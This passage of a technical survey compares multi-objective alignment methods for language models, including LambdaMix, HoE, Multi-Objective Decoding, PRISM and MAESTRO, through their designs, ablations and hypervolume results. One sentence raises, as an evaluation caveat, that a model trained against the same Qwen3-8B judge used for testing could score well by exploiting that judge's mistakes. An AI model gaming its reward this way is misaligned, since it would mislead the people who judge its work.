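This is the same formula as for a soup of adapters, but the training differs. At each update, LambdaMix takes a λ, mixes the adapters in those proportions, and samples eight responses from the mixed model for each of eight prompts. It scores every response with all the rewards. GDPO then uses the same λ to turn the scores into advantages, and the gradient passes back through the mixture to the adapters.

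Every B_i starts at zero, as in an ordinary adapter, and each A_i starts with different random values. In the first updates, the adapters differ only in these values.

As in the earlier linear designs, the weights move along a straight line when λ changes between two objectives. But with two rank-8 adapters, the ends of LambdaMix's line can differ by an update of rank 16 in each matrix, compared with rank 4 for PARM's default design and rank 2 for Panacea.

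A separate adapter for each objective adds 65,536 parameters per 4096 by 4096 matrix, compared with 8,192 for Panacea and 16 for PARM. The total is still small, at 13.2 million for two objectives on a 9-billion-parameter model.

### Why the adapters are not specialists

It would be natural to call the two adapters the helpfulness adapter and the harmlessness adapter, but neither trains on a single reward. If G is the gradient for the mixed weight matrix, the gradients for adapter i are

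$$\nabla_{B_i}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\lambda_i\,G A_i^{\top},\qquad \nabla_{A_i}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\lambda_i\,B_i^{\top}G$$

G comes from the combined advantage, so both adapters learn from every objective with nonzero weight. As with CLP's copies, λ_i only determines how strongly adapter i responds, which is enough to make adapter 1 lean toward the first objective.

The frozen base model is a second reason for LambdaMix's adapters to overlap. In PaLoRA, the main weights can learn whatever helps all the tasks. In LambdaMix, an improvement that should apply at every λ has to be in both adapters. If their updates are S + D_1 and S + D_2, the mixture is S + λ_1D_1 + λ_2D_2, so the shared part S stays the same at every weighting. Storing S twice takes up some of each adapter's eight ranks, whereas Panacea stores its shared part once.

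How much the adapters share also depends on the weightings used in training, and LambdaMix uses very few. It cycles through four starting vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random vector that is kept for the whole run. It replaces the zeros with 10⁻⁸, then applies PaLoRA's formula, which moves the vectors outward from the centre, with an exponent of s/150 at update s.

With these numbers, the gradual phase is short. By update 38 of 500, the vector that starts as (1, 0) puts more than 0.99 of the weight on the first objective. After that, a typical cycle of four updates trains adapter 1 almost entirely on its own reward, then adapter 2 almost entirely on its own reward, then both on an equal mix. The remaining update uses the random vector, which also shifts away from equal weights, so a draw of (0.6, 0.4) would end at about (0.79, 0.21).

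For most of the run, therefore, about half of the updates resemble the training of specialists, and joint training happens mainly at equal weights. Most of the eleven weightings used in the tests never come up after the first few updates, so the model has to interpolate between the ones it was trained on. The results suggest that it usually does this well. On the 9-billion-parameter model's helpfulness and harmlessness test, ten of the eleven weightings were non-dominated.

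LambdaMix also jumps straight from one end of the range to the other, which PaLoRA's schedule was meant to avoid. The jumps probably do less damage in LambdaMix because the two ends train different adapters and the base model stays frozen.

### Models, tasks and training

Karouzos and Aletras used four open models: Qwen3-4B, Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B, where the last part of each name gives the number of parameters in billions. They trained on three tasks with two objectives each, although only the two largest models did the SynthPAI task:

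| Dataset | Objectives | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 38,641 | 1,354 |
| GSM8K with added constraints | Correct answer, compliance | 7,473 | 300 |
| SynthPAI | Wording retained, personal clues removed | 728 | 111 |

Reward models score the PKU-SafeRLHF responses. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, each with two extra instructions, such as using at most 40 words, avoiding commas or writing the whole response in JSON. Code checks both the answer and the instructions. The objectives conflict because working through a problem step by step makes the response longer.

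SynthPAI contains synthetic forum comments. The model must rewrite each comment to keep the original wording but no longer reveal an attribute of its author, such as age or occupation. Word overlap with the original measures the first objective. Qwen3-8B measures the second by judging whether the attribute can still be inferred from the rewritten comment.

Training ran for 500 updates of 64 responses each, for a total of 32,000 responses to 4,000 prompts. Those 4,000 prompts equal about a tenth of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, a little over half of the GSM8K problems, or more than five passes through the SynthPAI comments.

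### Letting λ set the mixture, the reward weights or both

In LambdaMix, λ does two jobs: it sets the adapter mixture that writes the responses, and it sets the reward weights that judge them. The central ablation, on Qwen3.5-9B, fixes one or both of these at (0.5, 0.5) during training. Every version has the same two adapters and the same training budget, and the test runs each of them with eleven adapter mixtures:

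| Task | What λ sets in training | Hypervolume | Span, first objective | Span, second objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Mixture and reward weights | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Mixture only | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| GSM8K | Mixture and reward weights | 0.810 | 0.287 | 0.110 |
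| GSM8K | Mixture only | 0.662 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| GSM8K | Reward weights only | 0.632 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| SynthPAI | Mixture and reward weights | 0.386 | 0.050 | 0.072 |
| SynthPAI | Mixture only | 0.324 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| SynthPAI | Reward weights only | 0.324 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The helpfulness span is 1.93 when λ sets both the mixture and the reward weights, but only 0.12 when it sets the mixture alone and 0.14 when it sets the reward weights alone. The span is also 0.12 when λ sets neither, so the two partial versions hardly steer at all. Their small spans probably come from chance differences between the adapters. On SynthPAI, the second objective's span of 0.009 corresponds to one comment out of 111.

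We would expect these failures from the training objectives. If λ sets only the mixture, training pushes every mixture toward the same equal balance, so nothing rewards different mixtures for behaving differently. If λ sets only the reward weights, the model generates text with the same mixture every time and receives no information about which weights apply, so at best it can satisfy them on average.

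The ablation therefore confirms that λ has to affect both the model and its rewards, which is true of any conditioned policy, including one given λ in the prompt. The ablation doesn't show that applying λ through a mixture of adapters works better than applying it through the prompt or the singular values. A later section compares these options, and LambdaMix had the highest hypervolume of the conditioned methods on the first two tasks.

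Training toward one fixed balance, without conditioning, achieves most of the gain in hypervolume on PKU-SafeRLHF. It raises the hypervolume from 0.685 for the untrained Qwen3.5-9B to 0.820. Conditioning on λ raises it to 0.874.

### Where separate normalisation helps and hurts

Karouzos and Aletras also trained every model without standardising the rewards separately. The table gives hypervolume for both versions:

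| Task | Model | With separate normalisation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.768 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.703 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.848 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.827 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | 0.737 |
| GSM8K | Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.514 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.759 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.898 |
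| SynthPAI | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.438 |
| SynthPAI | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.455 |

Normalisation helped all four models on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the scores come from reward models with no natural scale. On the other two tasks it helped in two cases and hurt in four. Two of the four drops are small, and one of these, a drop of 0.009 for the 27-billion-parameter model on SynthPAI, amounts to roughly one test comment. The other two, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and Qwen3.5-9B on SynthPAI, are too large to dismiss.

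The rewards in these two tasks already lie between 0 and 1, so normalisation is less necessary. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that it may do harm by exaggerating small differences. For example, the policy might write eight responses to a GSM8K problem, of which four have the right answer and seven satisfy both constraints. The eighth has the right answer but satisfies only one constraint. After standardisation, each wrong answer scores 0.94 below the average for correctness, while the response that misses one constraint scores 2.47 below the average for constraint satisfaction.

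At equal weights, the right answer with one missed constraint then gets −0.77, while a wrong answer that meets both constraints gets −0.29, so training discourages the right answer more strongly. With raw scores, the right answer gets 0.75 and the wrong one 0.50.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, identified the same weakness in GDPO. An objective that the model has almost mastered keeps its influence as long as its scores vary a little within the groups. They multiply each objective's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward's position between its minimum (s = 0) and maximum (s = 1). With γ = 1, formatting at s = 0.95 keeps 5% of its weight, and correctness at s = 0.4 keeps 60%. This improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths benchmarks, though each configuration was trained only once. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025),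 in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, also shift weight during training toward objectives with more room to improve.

Neither correction carries over easily to a conditioned policy. Both change the weights according to training progress, whereas LambdaMix is supposed to train each mixture for the weights a user will later request. A user who puts 0.9 on formatting presumably wants formatting to count even after the model has nearly mastered it.

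The comparison in the table may also not isolate the effect of scale. Without separate normalisation, the raw weighted sums appear to go straight to the batch step, which compares responses to different prompts. A mediocre response could then get a positive advantage just because its prompt was easy. If so, some of the benefit on PKU-SafeRLHF comes from comparing responses within their group, which ordinary GRPO also does.

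### Two objectives, one run

Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix only with two objectives. PaLoRA handled seven tasks on a robotics dataset, where its adapters increased the parameter count by 62%, but the tasks were supervised and the network was small. Adding objectives also reduces each adapter's share of the gradient at balanced weightings. With equal weights, the share falls from a half with two objectives to a tenth with ten. Cycling through all the extreme weightings also takes longer.

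They report no repeated training runs or error bars, and each test score comes from one response per prompt. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both spans in the central ablation are more than ten times as large when λ serves both purposes as in any of the controls, which is very unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On GSM8K the spans are five to six times as large, and on SynthPAI's second objective the difference is eight test comments against two. Several of the normalisation results differ by only one or two hundredths in hypervolume, which could be due to chance.

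The SynthPAI test uses the same Qwen3-8B judge that supplied the training reward, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would score well without hiding anything from a different reader.

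## Routing among adapters and mixing predictions: HoE and PRISM

In the adapter designs covered so far, λ fixes one set of weights for every token of the response. A mixture of 60% helpfulness adapter and 40% harmlessness adapter keeps that ratio whether the model is writing a greeting or a warning. Other methods let the balance change as the model runs, either by using small routers inside the network to choose among adapters for each token or by mixing several models' next-token predictions.

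*Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents HoE, a hierarchical mixture-of-experts that uses routers.

### Extracting adapters from finished models

HoE starts from specialists that already exist, one per objective. Subtracting the base model's weights from a specialist's gives a full-size matrix of differences τ_i for each layer. HoE compresses it with a singular value decomposition, keeping only the r largest singular values:

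$$\tau_i\;\approx\;\sum_{j=1}^{r}\sigma_ju_jv_j^{\top}=B_iA_i$$

At rank 128, the adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 1.05 million parameters, a sixteenth as many as the full matrix but 16 times as many as a rank-8 adapter.

In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Li and colleagues describe extracting a maths adapter from a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned for maths. They subtracted the chat model's weights from the maths model's, set the smallest 40% of the differences to zero, kept 128 singular values and multiplied the result by 1.9. Adding this adapter to the chat model raised its accuracy on GSM8K from about 26% to about 68%, close to the maths model's 70.6%. They chose the factor of 1.9 using test results, so the 68% may be slightly too high.

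Because a plain average of specialists can perform poorly at intermediate weightings, HoE adds an adapter for equal weights. It merges the full difference matrices with a rule that enlarges entries useful to all the objectives and suppresses conflicting ones, then compresses the result as before. None of these steps requires training. In a test that combined Chinese, maths and coding, the merging rule solved 54.3% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 48.7% for adding the differences. Compression reduced this to 50.4%, removing most of the rule's advantage in maths but less than half of its advantage in coding.

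### Routing by request, layer and token

A router in HoE is a set of small linear layers, one beside each adapted weight matrix. Each layer takes the matrix's input vector x and scores each of the m nearest adapters. HoE trains a separate router for each weighting with PPO and a smoothed Tchebycheff rule while the adapters stay frozen.

When a request arrives, HoE finds the m adapters or routers whose weightings are closest to the user's λ and writes λ as a weighted average of them. This happens once per request. The selected routers then set the adapter proportions ω_j separately for each token in each adapted matrix:

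$$W_0x+\sum_j\omega_j(x)\,B_jA_jx$$

Suppose there are adapters at (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and a router at (0.75, 0.25). A user's λ of (0.65, 0.35) equals 0.4 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.6 × (0.75, 0.25), so the merged adapter at (0.5, 0.5) gets 0.4 of the total weight directly and the router distributes the other 0.6. If the router gives 70% of its share to the merged adapter and 30% to the helpfulness adapter at (1, 0), their final weights are 0.82 and 0.18. For the next token, the router might split its share 20 to 80, which gives final weights of 0.52 and 0.48.

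In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what to say to a friend whose heavy makeup looks like a clown's. With nearly equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the model suggested telling her she looks beautiful without makeup. In the only matrix Li and colleagues plotted, the helpfulness adapter dominated at the start of the answer ("Maybe you could say something like"), and the other two had more influence on the compliment.

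An ablation on Llama 3.1 8B shows how much the routers add. The scores are average rewards on prompts from Personalized Soups:

| Components | Helpful, harmless | Harmless, humorous | Humorous, helpful | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 adapters, 1 router | 0.97 | 1.58 | 1.53 | 1.03 |
| 4 adapters, no router | 1.01 | 1.70 | 1.69 | 1.06 |
| 4 adapters, 1 router | 1.02 | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.03 |
| 4 adapters, 3 routers | 1.05 | 1.86 | 1.91 | 1.15 |

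The fourth adapter is the merged one. Adding three routers to the four adapters improved every score, but by at most 0.22. Routing can also introduce errors. Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, in *When the Model Said ‘No Comment’, We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead*, describe unreliable output from misrouted experts as a weakness of mixture-of-experts alignment.

### How HoE compared with other methods

With two objectives, HoE's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups and Multi-Objective Decoding in all seven of the paper's tests, and it beat Rewards-in-Context (RiC) in five of them. With five objectives at equal weights, HoE averaged 62.1, compared with 61.1 for RiC and 58.2 for Rewarded Soups.

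However, HoE responded less to changes in the weights than RiC did. When the weights on complexity and verbosity each rose from 0.2 to 0.33, verbosity rose by 1.8 points with HoE and 6.1 with RiC. Correctness, whose weight had fallen, dropped by 0.8 points with HoE and 8.3 with RiC.

In tests with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, HoE had the highest score in 11 of 14 settings. The three exceptions included both settings that combined helpfulness with harmlessness. In the one that used HelpSteer2 prompts, HoE scored 0.66, barely above the starting model's 0.63 and lower than all seven other methods in the table, including Rewarded Soups (0.74) and PARM (0.95).

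The baselines also have a problem. With all the weight on helpfulness, Rewarded Soups and Multi-Objective Decoding both reduce to the helpfulness specialist, and HoE should be close to a compressed copy of it. Li and colleagues write that all three methods used the same specialists, so their scores should be similar. But in the 2025 preprint, HoE scored 3.05 on the Personalized Soups prompts, while the other two scored 0.88 and 0.94, below the starting model's 1.15. Routing can't explain a gap this large, because there is nothing to mix at this weighting. Probably either the baselines used weaker specialists or HoE's rescaling made its adapters stronger. The 2026 version leaves these baseline scores blank. HoE's lead at mixed weightings is therefore weak evidence for routing, and the ablation is better evidence of what the routers contribute.

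### One trained model per objective

The first limitation Li and colleagues list is that HoE needs a trained model for each objective, and one may not exist. Public models cover maths, coding and general helpfulness, but a company with its own tone or safety policy would probably have to train a specialist model.

With three objectives on Llama 2 7B, HoE's two routers each took 3.2 hours to train on four A100 GPUs, while each specialist took 42 hours. Training all of HoE from scratch takes about 132 hours, compared with 91 for RiC's seven runs. Karouzos and Aletras needed three training stages for the version of HoE in their comparison, which the next section covers.

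The routers are small, although the paper gives their size as 8 million parameters in one place and 80 million in another. The smaller figure fits the design better, since a router that scores three adapters at every matrix of Llama 2 7B has about 3.4 million parameters. Generating text takes 1.23 times as long as with a single model. This extra time is hard to avoid, since a developer can't add the adapters into W_0 in advance when their proportions depend on x.

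### Multi-Objective Decoding: mixing next-token predictions

Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD), which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, introduced, leaves the specialists' weights alone. It runs all of them on the same text and mixes their log-probabilities for the next token:

$$\log p(y_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\log\pi_i(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})+\text{constant}$$

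MOD then outputs the token with the highest score. This rule follows from the formula in the section on CLP, under which mixing perfect specialists this way gives the ideal policy for any λ.

Suppose a user asks a risky question and only three first tokens are possible. The table uses invented probabilities:

| Token | Helpful specialist | Harmless specialist | Weighted log-probability at (0.5, 0.5) | Mixed, λ = (0.5, 0.5) | Mixed, λ = (0.8, 0.2) |
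|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.02 | −2.13 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| "Sorry" | 0.02 | 0.70 | −2.13 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| "While" | 0.28 | 0.28 | −1.27 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

For "Sure" at equal weights, the weighted log-probability is 0.5 × (−0.36) + 0.5 × (−3.91) = −2.13. Taking exponentials gives 0.118, 0.118 and 0.280 for the three tokens, and dividing by their total gives the mixed probabilities. MOD outputs "While", which neither specialist would have produced alone. With weights of (0.8, 0.2), it outputs "Sure". Averaging the probabilities directly at equal weights would give 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28, so "While" would rank last. Mixing log-probabilities penalises any token to which one specialist assigns a very low probability.

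The theory applies to whole responses, but MOD mixes predictions one token at a time, which Shi and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose two specialists are each equally likely to begin a response with A or B. After B, they agree on how to continue, but after A, each gives probability 0.99 to a continuation that the other gives 0.01. Mixing whole responses at equal weights would produce a response beginning with B 83% of the time. Mixing token by token gives A and B equal probability, because the specialists disagree only after the first token.

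Parameter averaging has no comparable guarantee, even with perfect specialists. Shi and colleagues point out that two attention layers can behave identically but have matrices of opposite sign, which cancel out when averaged. The same can happen to adapter factors that are averaged separately. If the specialists differ only in their final linear layer, averaging their parameters is equivalent to mixing their log-probabilities.

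In an assistant test with three equally weighted objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than parameter averaging's. On harmlessness and humour, MOD did worse than models trained separately for each weighting.

As with PARM, the models must share a vocabulary but can differ in size. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality:

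| Model or weighting | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Toxic output (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| Quality model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| MOD, (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| MOD, (0.75, 0.10, 0.15) | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

Both mixtures were better at reasoning than any of the three models, but the equal mixture was worse at coding than all three. A developer would therefore have to test each weighting, since a mixture can score above or below all the specialists.

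MOD's main drawback is that every specialist has to run for every token. With three specialists, Li and colleagues found that generation took 3.10 times as long as with one model. If the specialists are adapters on a shared base model, MOD needs less memory but still has to compute each specialist's prediction.

### PRISM: branches trained together

MOD's specialists never meet during training. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, a different team from the one behind preference vectors, also mix predictions but train all the components together. Their method, PRISM, has one positive branch for each reward and a single negative branch that learns what bad responses look like. The mixture favours what the positive branches predict and steers away from what the negative branch predicts:

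$$\log p(y_t)=(1+\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lambda_k\log\pi_k^{+}(y_t)-\gamma\log\pi^{-}(y_t)+\text{constant}$$

Here γ sets the strength of the negative branch. The positive weights add up to 1 + γ so that all the coefficients sum to 1, as they do in MOD.

In the three-token example, the negative branch might give a probability of 0.45 to "Sure" because it leads to harmful answers, 0.45 to "Sorry" because it leads to unhelpful ones, and 0.10 to "While". With γ = 0.1 and equal weights, the probability of "While" rises from 0.54 to 0.60.

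PRISM's branches share one network, but each has its own learned prefix, a short sequence of trained vectors attached to the user's prompt. Training the positive branches also updates the network, so PRISM is not an adapter on a frozen model. Training the negative branch updates only its prefix, which keeps the shared network from learning to write bad responses.

During training, the mixture writes a group of responses and every reward scores them. Each positive branch learns from its own reward's group-relative advantages. The negative branch combines the advantages A_k from all the rewards:

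$$A^-=c-\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{m}\sigma(A_k)\Big)^{1/m}$$

where σ is the logistic function and c is a constant. With c = 0.5, a response that is average on two rewards gets zero. A response with advantages of +1.5 and −1.5 gets +0.11, so the negative branch becomes more likely to write it. An ordinary average of the two σ values would have treated it as neutral. The product makes one serious failure count even when the response does well on the other reward.

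Liang and colleagues argue that rewards compete less with separate branches than when training adds the rewards together first. Some competition remains because every positive branch still changes the same shared network. In a test of tool calling with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the separate positive branches with a shared one lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 34.4%. Removing the negative branch lowered it to 34.8%, and training each branch on responses it had generated itself lowered it to 34.6%. These differences are small, but all three changes also lowered the other two scores in the test.

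PRISM runs all m + 1 branches as one batch, so generating a token takes about as long as with a single branch, but computation and memory still grow with the number of branches.

### PRISM's results

PRISM's largest gain was on science questions with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model. It averaged 62.7, compared with 45.0 for GDPO, the best alternative. Most of the gain came from formatting. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, 81% of PRISM's answers had the required format, compared with 28% for the best alternative. Accuracy differed much less, at 33.0% compared with 30.8%.

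With Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liang and colleagues report a lead of 8.0 points, but the GPQA average in their table doesn't match the three scores it is based on, and correcting it reduces the lead to 2.6. With the 3-billion-parameter version, the lead was 0.6. On tool calling, PRISM was slightly better than GDPO at formatting (95.2% to 93.8%) and about equal on the stricter measure of accuracy (36.2% to 36.4%). It also had the highest helpfulness and harmlessness scores on three sets of assistant prompts, by 0.14 or less on most of them.

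These results all concern overall quality. Liang and colleagues tested control over the trade-off at only three weightings. In each, γ was 0.05 and λ gave about 0.52 to one of the three objectives and 0.24 to each of the others. Each objective scored highest when it had the largest weight. Formatting reached 98.1% under its own largest weight, lower than the 99.3% in PRISM's main result on the same set of questions. Because all three weightings were near the centre, the test doesn't show how the model behaves toward the extremes, which Karouzos and Aletras later tested.

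## Adapters, prompts and averaging tested side by side

Two papers from late 2026 compared several of these methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and each found that its own method was best. In October, Lee and colleagues reported that their prompt-conditioned policy, MAESTRO, beat both averaging and Panacea. In November, Karouzos and Aletras reported that LambdaMix, with its jointly trained adapters, beat prompt conditioning. The table gives the hypervolumes from both papers. The units differ, so only the order within each column is meaningful:

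| Method | Lee and colleagues | Karouzos and Aletras |
|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | – | 0.874 |
| Prompt conditioning | 10.59 (MAESTRO) | 0.776 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | – |
| HoE | – | 0.760 |
| Plain averaging (Rewarded Soups) | 8.79 | 0.743 |
| MOC | – | 0.710 |
| PRISM | – | 0.696 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.691 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | – |
| Untrained base model | – | 0.685 |

Lee and colleagues report averages over five seeds, using Llama 2 7B on BeaverTails. Karouzos and Aletras report results from single runs, using Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF.

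The columns agree where they overlap, with a prompt-conditioned policy ranked above plain averaging and plain averaging above Panacea in both. The papers seem to disagree about prompts and adapters because they tested different versions of each. The only jointly trained adapter in the October paper was Panacea's, and the prompt-conditioned policy in the November paper was simpler than MAESTRO. Neither paper tested the other's top-ranked method, so MAESTRO and LambdaMix have not yet been compared directly.

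### Two prompt-conditioned policies

MAESTRO's prompt gives the weights as percentages in a plain sentence and then describes each objective. Karouzos and Aletras put the weights at the end of the prompt and name the objectives with unexplained labels such as "pku_helpfulness" and "ifeval_constraint". MAESTRO steered less well without its descriptions, so the wording probably matters, even though a model can learn during training what a label means.

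The training also differed, though both policies learned from a similar number of responses, about 34,000 for MAESTRO and 32,000 for the simpler policy. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 and went over each batch four times, while Karouzos and Aletras used 0.000001 and went over each batch once. In the 2024 experiments on Conditional Language Policy, prompt conditioning needed about six times as many steps as parameter averaging to become steerable. A short run at a low learning rate is therefore likely to hurt prompt conditioning more than it hurts a method that changes the weights directly.

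On Qwen3.5-9B, prompt conditioning's helpfulness score varied by only 0.30 across the weight settings, compared with 1.93 for LambdaMix. At equal weights the two methods were much closer, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of 5.38 and 8.16 for prompt conditioning and 5.59 and 8.49 for LambdaMix. On the paper's rescaled axes, those two points dominate areas of 0.762 and 0.787. The difference of 0.025 is only about a quarter of LambdaMix's lead in hypervolume. The rest comes from the other weight settings, to which prompt conditioning barely responded.

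### A gain that does not depend on λ

Some of LambdaMix's lead is unrelated to conditioning. The control with λ fixed at (0.5, 0.5) could hardly be steered, but its hypervolume of 0.820 was still higher than any baseline's.

The baseline closest to LambdaMix is the GDPO specialist for equal weights. It used the same algorithm, reward weights and number of responses, but with one ordinary adapter. Its scores of 5.04 and 7.75 dominate an area of 0.726, and all five GDPO specialists together reached 0.741. Something other than λ must have helped LambdaMix's adapters learn more from the same training.

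A likely candidate is the adapters' initial values. Because B starts at zero, the size of the early updates depends on the size of the random values in A. Karouzos and Aletras drew LambdaMix's A from a range of about ±0.35. The default in PEFT, the adapter library they used, is about ±0.016 for a matrix with 4096 inputs. They don't state the range for the baselines. If the baselines used the default, the same learning rate would have moved LambdaMix's weights roughly 20 times as far per early step.

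The published settings suggest that a higher learning rate would have improved prompt conditioning, averaging and the specialists, which would shrink LambdaMix's lead. Rerunning the baselines with the wider range of learning rates would test this. LambdaMix's wide span would still need another explanation, because the control with the same starting values had a helpfulness span of only 0.12.

MAESTRO's lead is less open to this objection. The method used the same training settings as the two soups, and it had a better front than Bone Soups at all three learning rates Lee and colleagues compared. It also stayed ahead when they rescored the responses with reward models that no method had trained on, whereas Rewards-in-Context fell well behind.

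Bone Soups may be somewhat better than its score indicates, though. Lee and colleagues left out its final extrapolation step because the published code tunes that step on data overlapping with the training set. They also found that its front collapsed at β = 0.6, so its performance depends on choosing β well.

### How the order changes with the task and the model

Karouzos and Aletras ran ten combinations of task and model. The table gives hypervolume for the main methods, with the separately normalised version of LambdaMix:

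| Task and model | LambdaMix | Prompt | HoE | Averaging | Panacea | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.440 | 0.784 | 0.624 | 0.373 | 0.367 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.737 | 0.633 | 0.620 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.691 | 0.685 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.766 | 0.748 | 0.707 | 0.697 |
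| GSM8K, Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.404 | 0.558 | 0.414 | 0.155 | 0.117 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | 0.534 | 0.581 | 0.593 | 0.542 | 0.490 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.522 | 0.686 | 0.685 | 0.483 | 0.466 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.572 | 0.823 | 0.796 | 0.497 | 0.479 |
| SynthPAI, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.332 | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.395 | 0.342 |
| SynthPAI, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.353 | 0.368 | 0.360 | 0.368 | 0.341 |

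Averaging beat prompt conditioning in seven of the ten comparisons, though in two of those the margin was about 0.01 or less. Prompt conditioning did better only on PKU-SafeRLHF, with the three Qwen models, so the Qwen3.5-9B result for helpfulness and harmlessness is not typical of how the two methods compare in this paper.

On GSM8K, the gap between averaging and prompt conditioning was largest with Qwen3.6-27B, but the Qwen3.5-9B results show the same pattern. As the reward weights changed, accuracy varied by 79 of the 300 problems with averaging and by only 8 with prompt conditioning. Each specialist in an average trains on one reward for its whole run, so the two ends of the range differ even if training is short. A prompt-conditioned policy has to learn to change its behaviour in response to the numbers in the prompt.

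On SynthPAI, the prompt may have conflicted with the reward weights. Every request asks for a "balanced operating point" that removes personal clues but preserves the comment's meaning and tone, even when a prompt-conditioned policy has nearly all its weight on wording. With Qwen3.5-9B, that policy scored below the untrained model.

Karouzos and Aletras appear to have used a pretrained version of Olmo without instruction tuning, whereas their Qwen models were already instruction-tuned. This would explain Olmo's low starting scores and its weak response to weights in the prompt, since prompt conditioning relies on a model that already follows written instructions fairly well. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on example responses before starting reinforcement learning, which gave MAESTRO a better starting point.

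HoE beat LambdaMix on Olmo in both tasks, but it used three training stages while LambdaMix used one. However, the PKU-SafeRLHF figures for Olmo are not fully consistent. The averages are supposed to mix the two GDPO specialists trained at the extremes. As the weight on helpfulness rose, the averaged model's helpfulness rose at every step, by 2.95 points in total, so the two adapters at the ends must differ by that much. But the helpfulness scores of the GDPO specialists in the same results span only 0.53 points. The averages must therefore use adapters other than the listed specialists, and HoE may use them too. The GSM8K figures for Olmo don't have this problem, so HoE's slightly larger lead there (0.558 to 0.529) is better evidence.

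HoE also beat the normalised LambdaMix on SynthPAI with Qwen3.5-9B. Without separate normalisation, LambdaMix scored 0.438 and came out slightly ahead.

The ranking of methods also changes between tasks in Lee and colleagues' tests. For humour and helpfulness, MAESTRO's lead over Bone Soups grew, with hypervolumes of 8.87 and 6.98. For summary quality and faithfulness, the two were nearly tied, at 1.48 and 1.47, and Rewards-in-Context, which came last on helpfulness and harmlessness, beat Rewarded Soups by 1.32 to 0.92. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. On the summary task, Panacea had the lowest hypervolume but the highest inner product.

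### Panacea's training settings

Panacea easily beat Rewarded Soups in its original 2024 tests but lost to averaging in both 2026 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. It barely trained in the November paper, where its hypervolume of 0.691 on Qwen3.5-9B was only 0.006 above the untrained model's. As the objective weights changed, each objective's score moved in the wrong direction in five of the ten steps, which is what random variation would produce.

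Zhong and colleagues trained Panacea very differently:

| Setting | Zhong and colleagues, RLHF | Lee and colleagues | Karouzos and Aletras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.002 | Best of 0.000001, 0.00001 and 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| KL strength | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Training length | Two passes through the data | 20.37 GPU hours | 500 updates |
| Layers with adapters | All attention and feed-forward layers | – | Some attention matrices |

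The KL strengths aren't directly comparable because they depend on the scale of the rewards. The more serious difference is that Karouzos and Aletras used a learning rate 2,000 times lower than the original, and Panacea's design makes it especially sensitive to a low rate.

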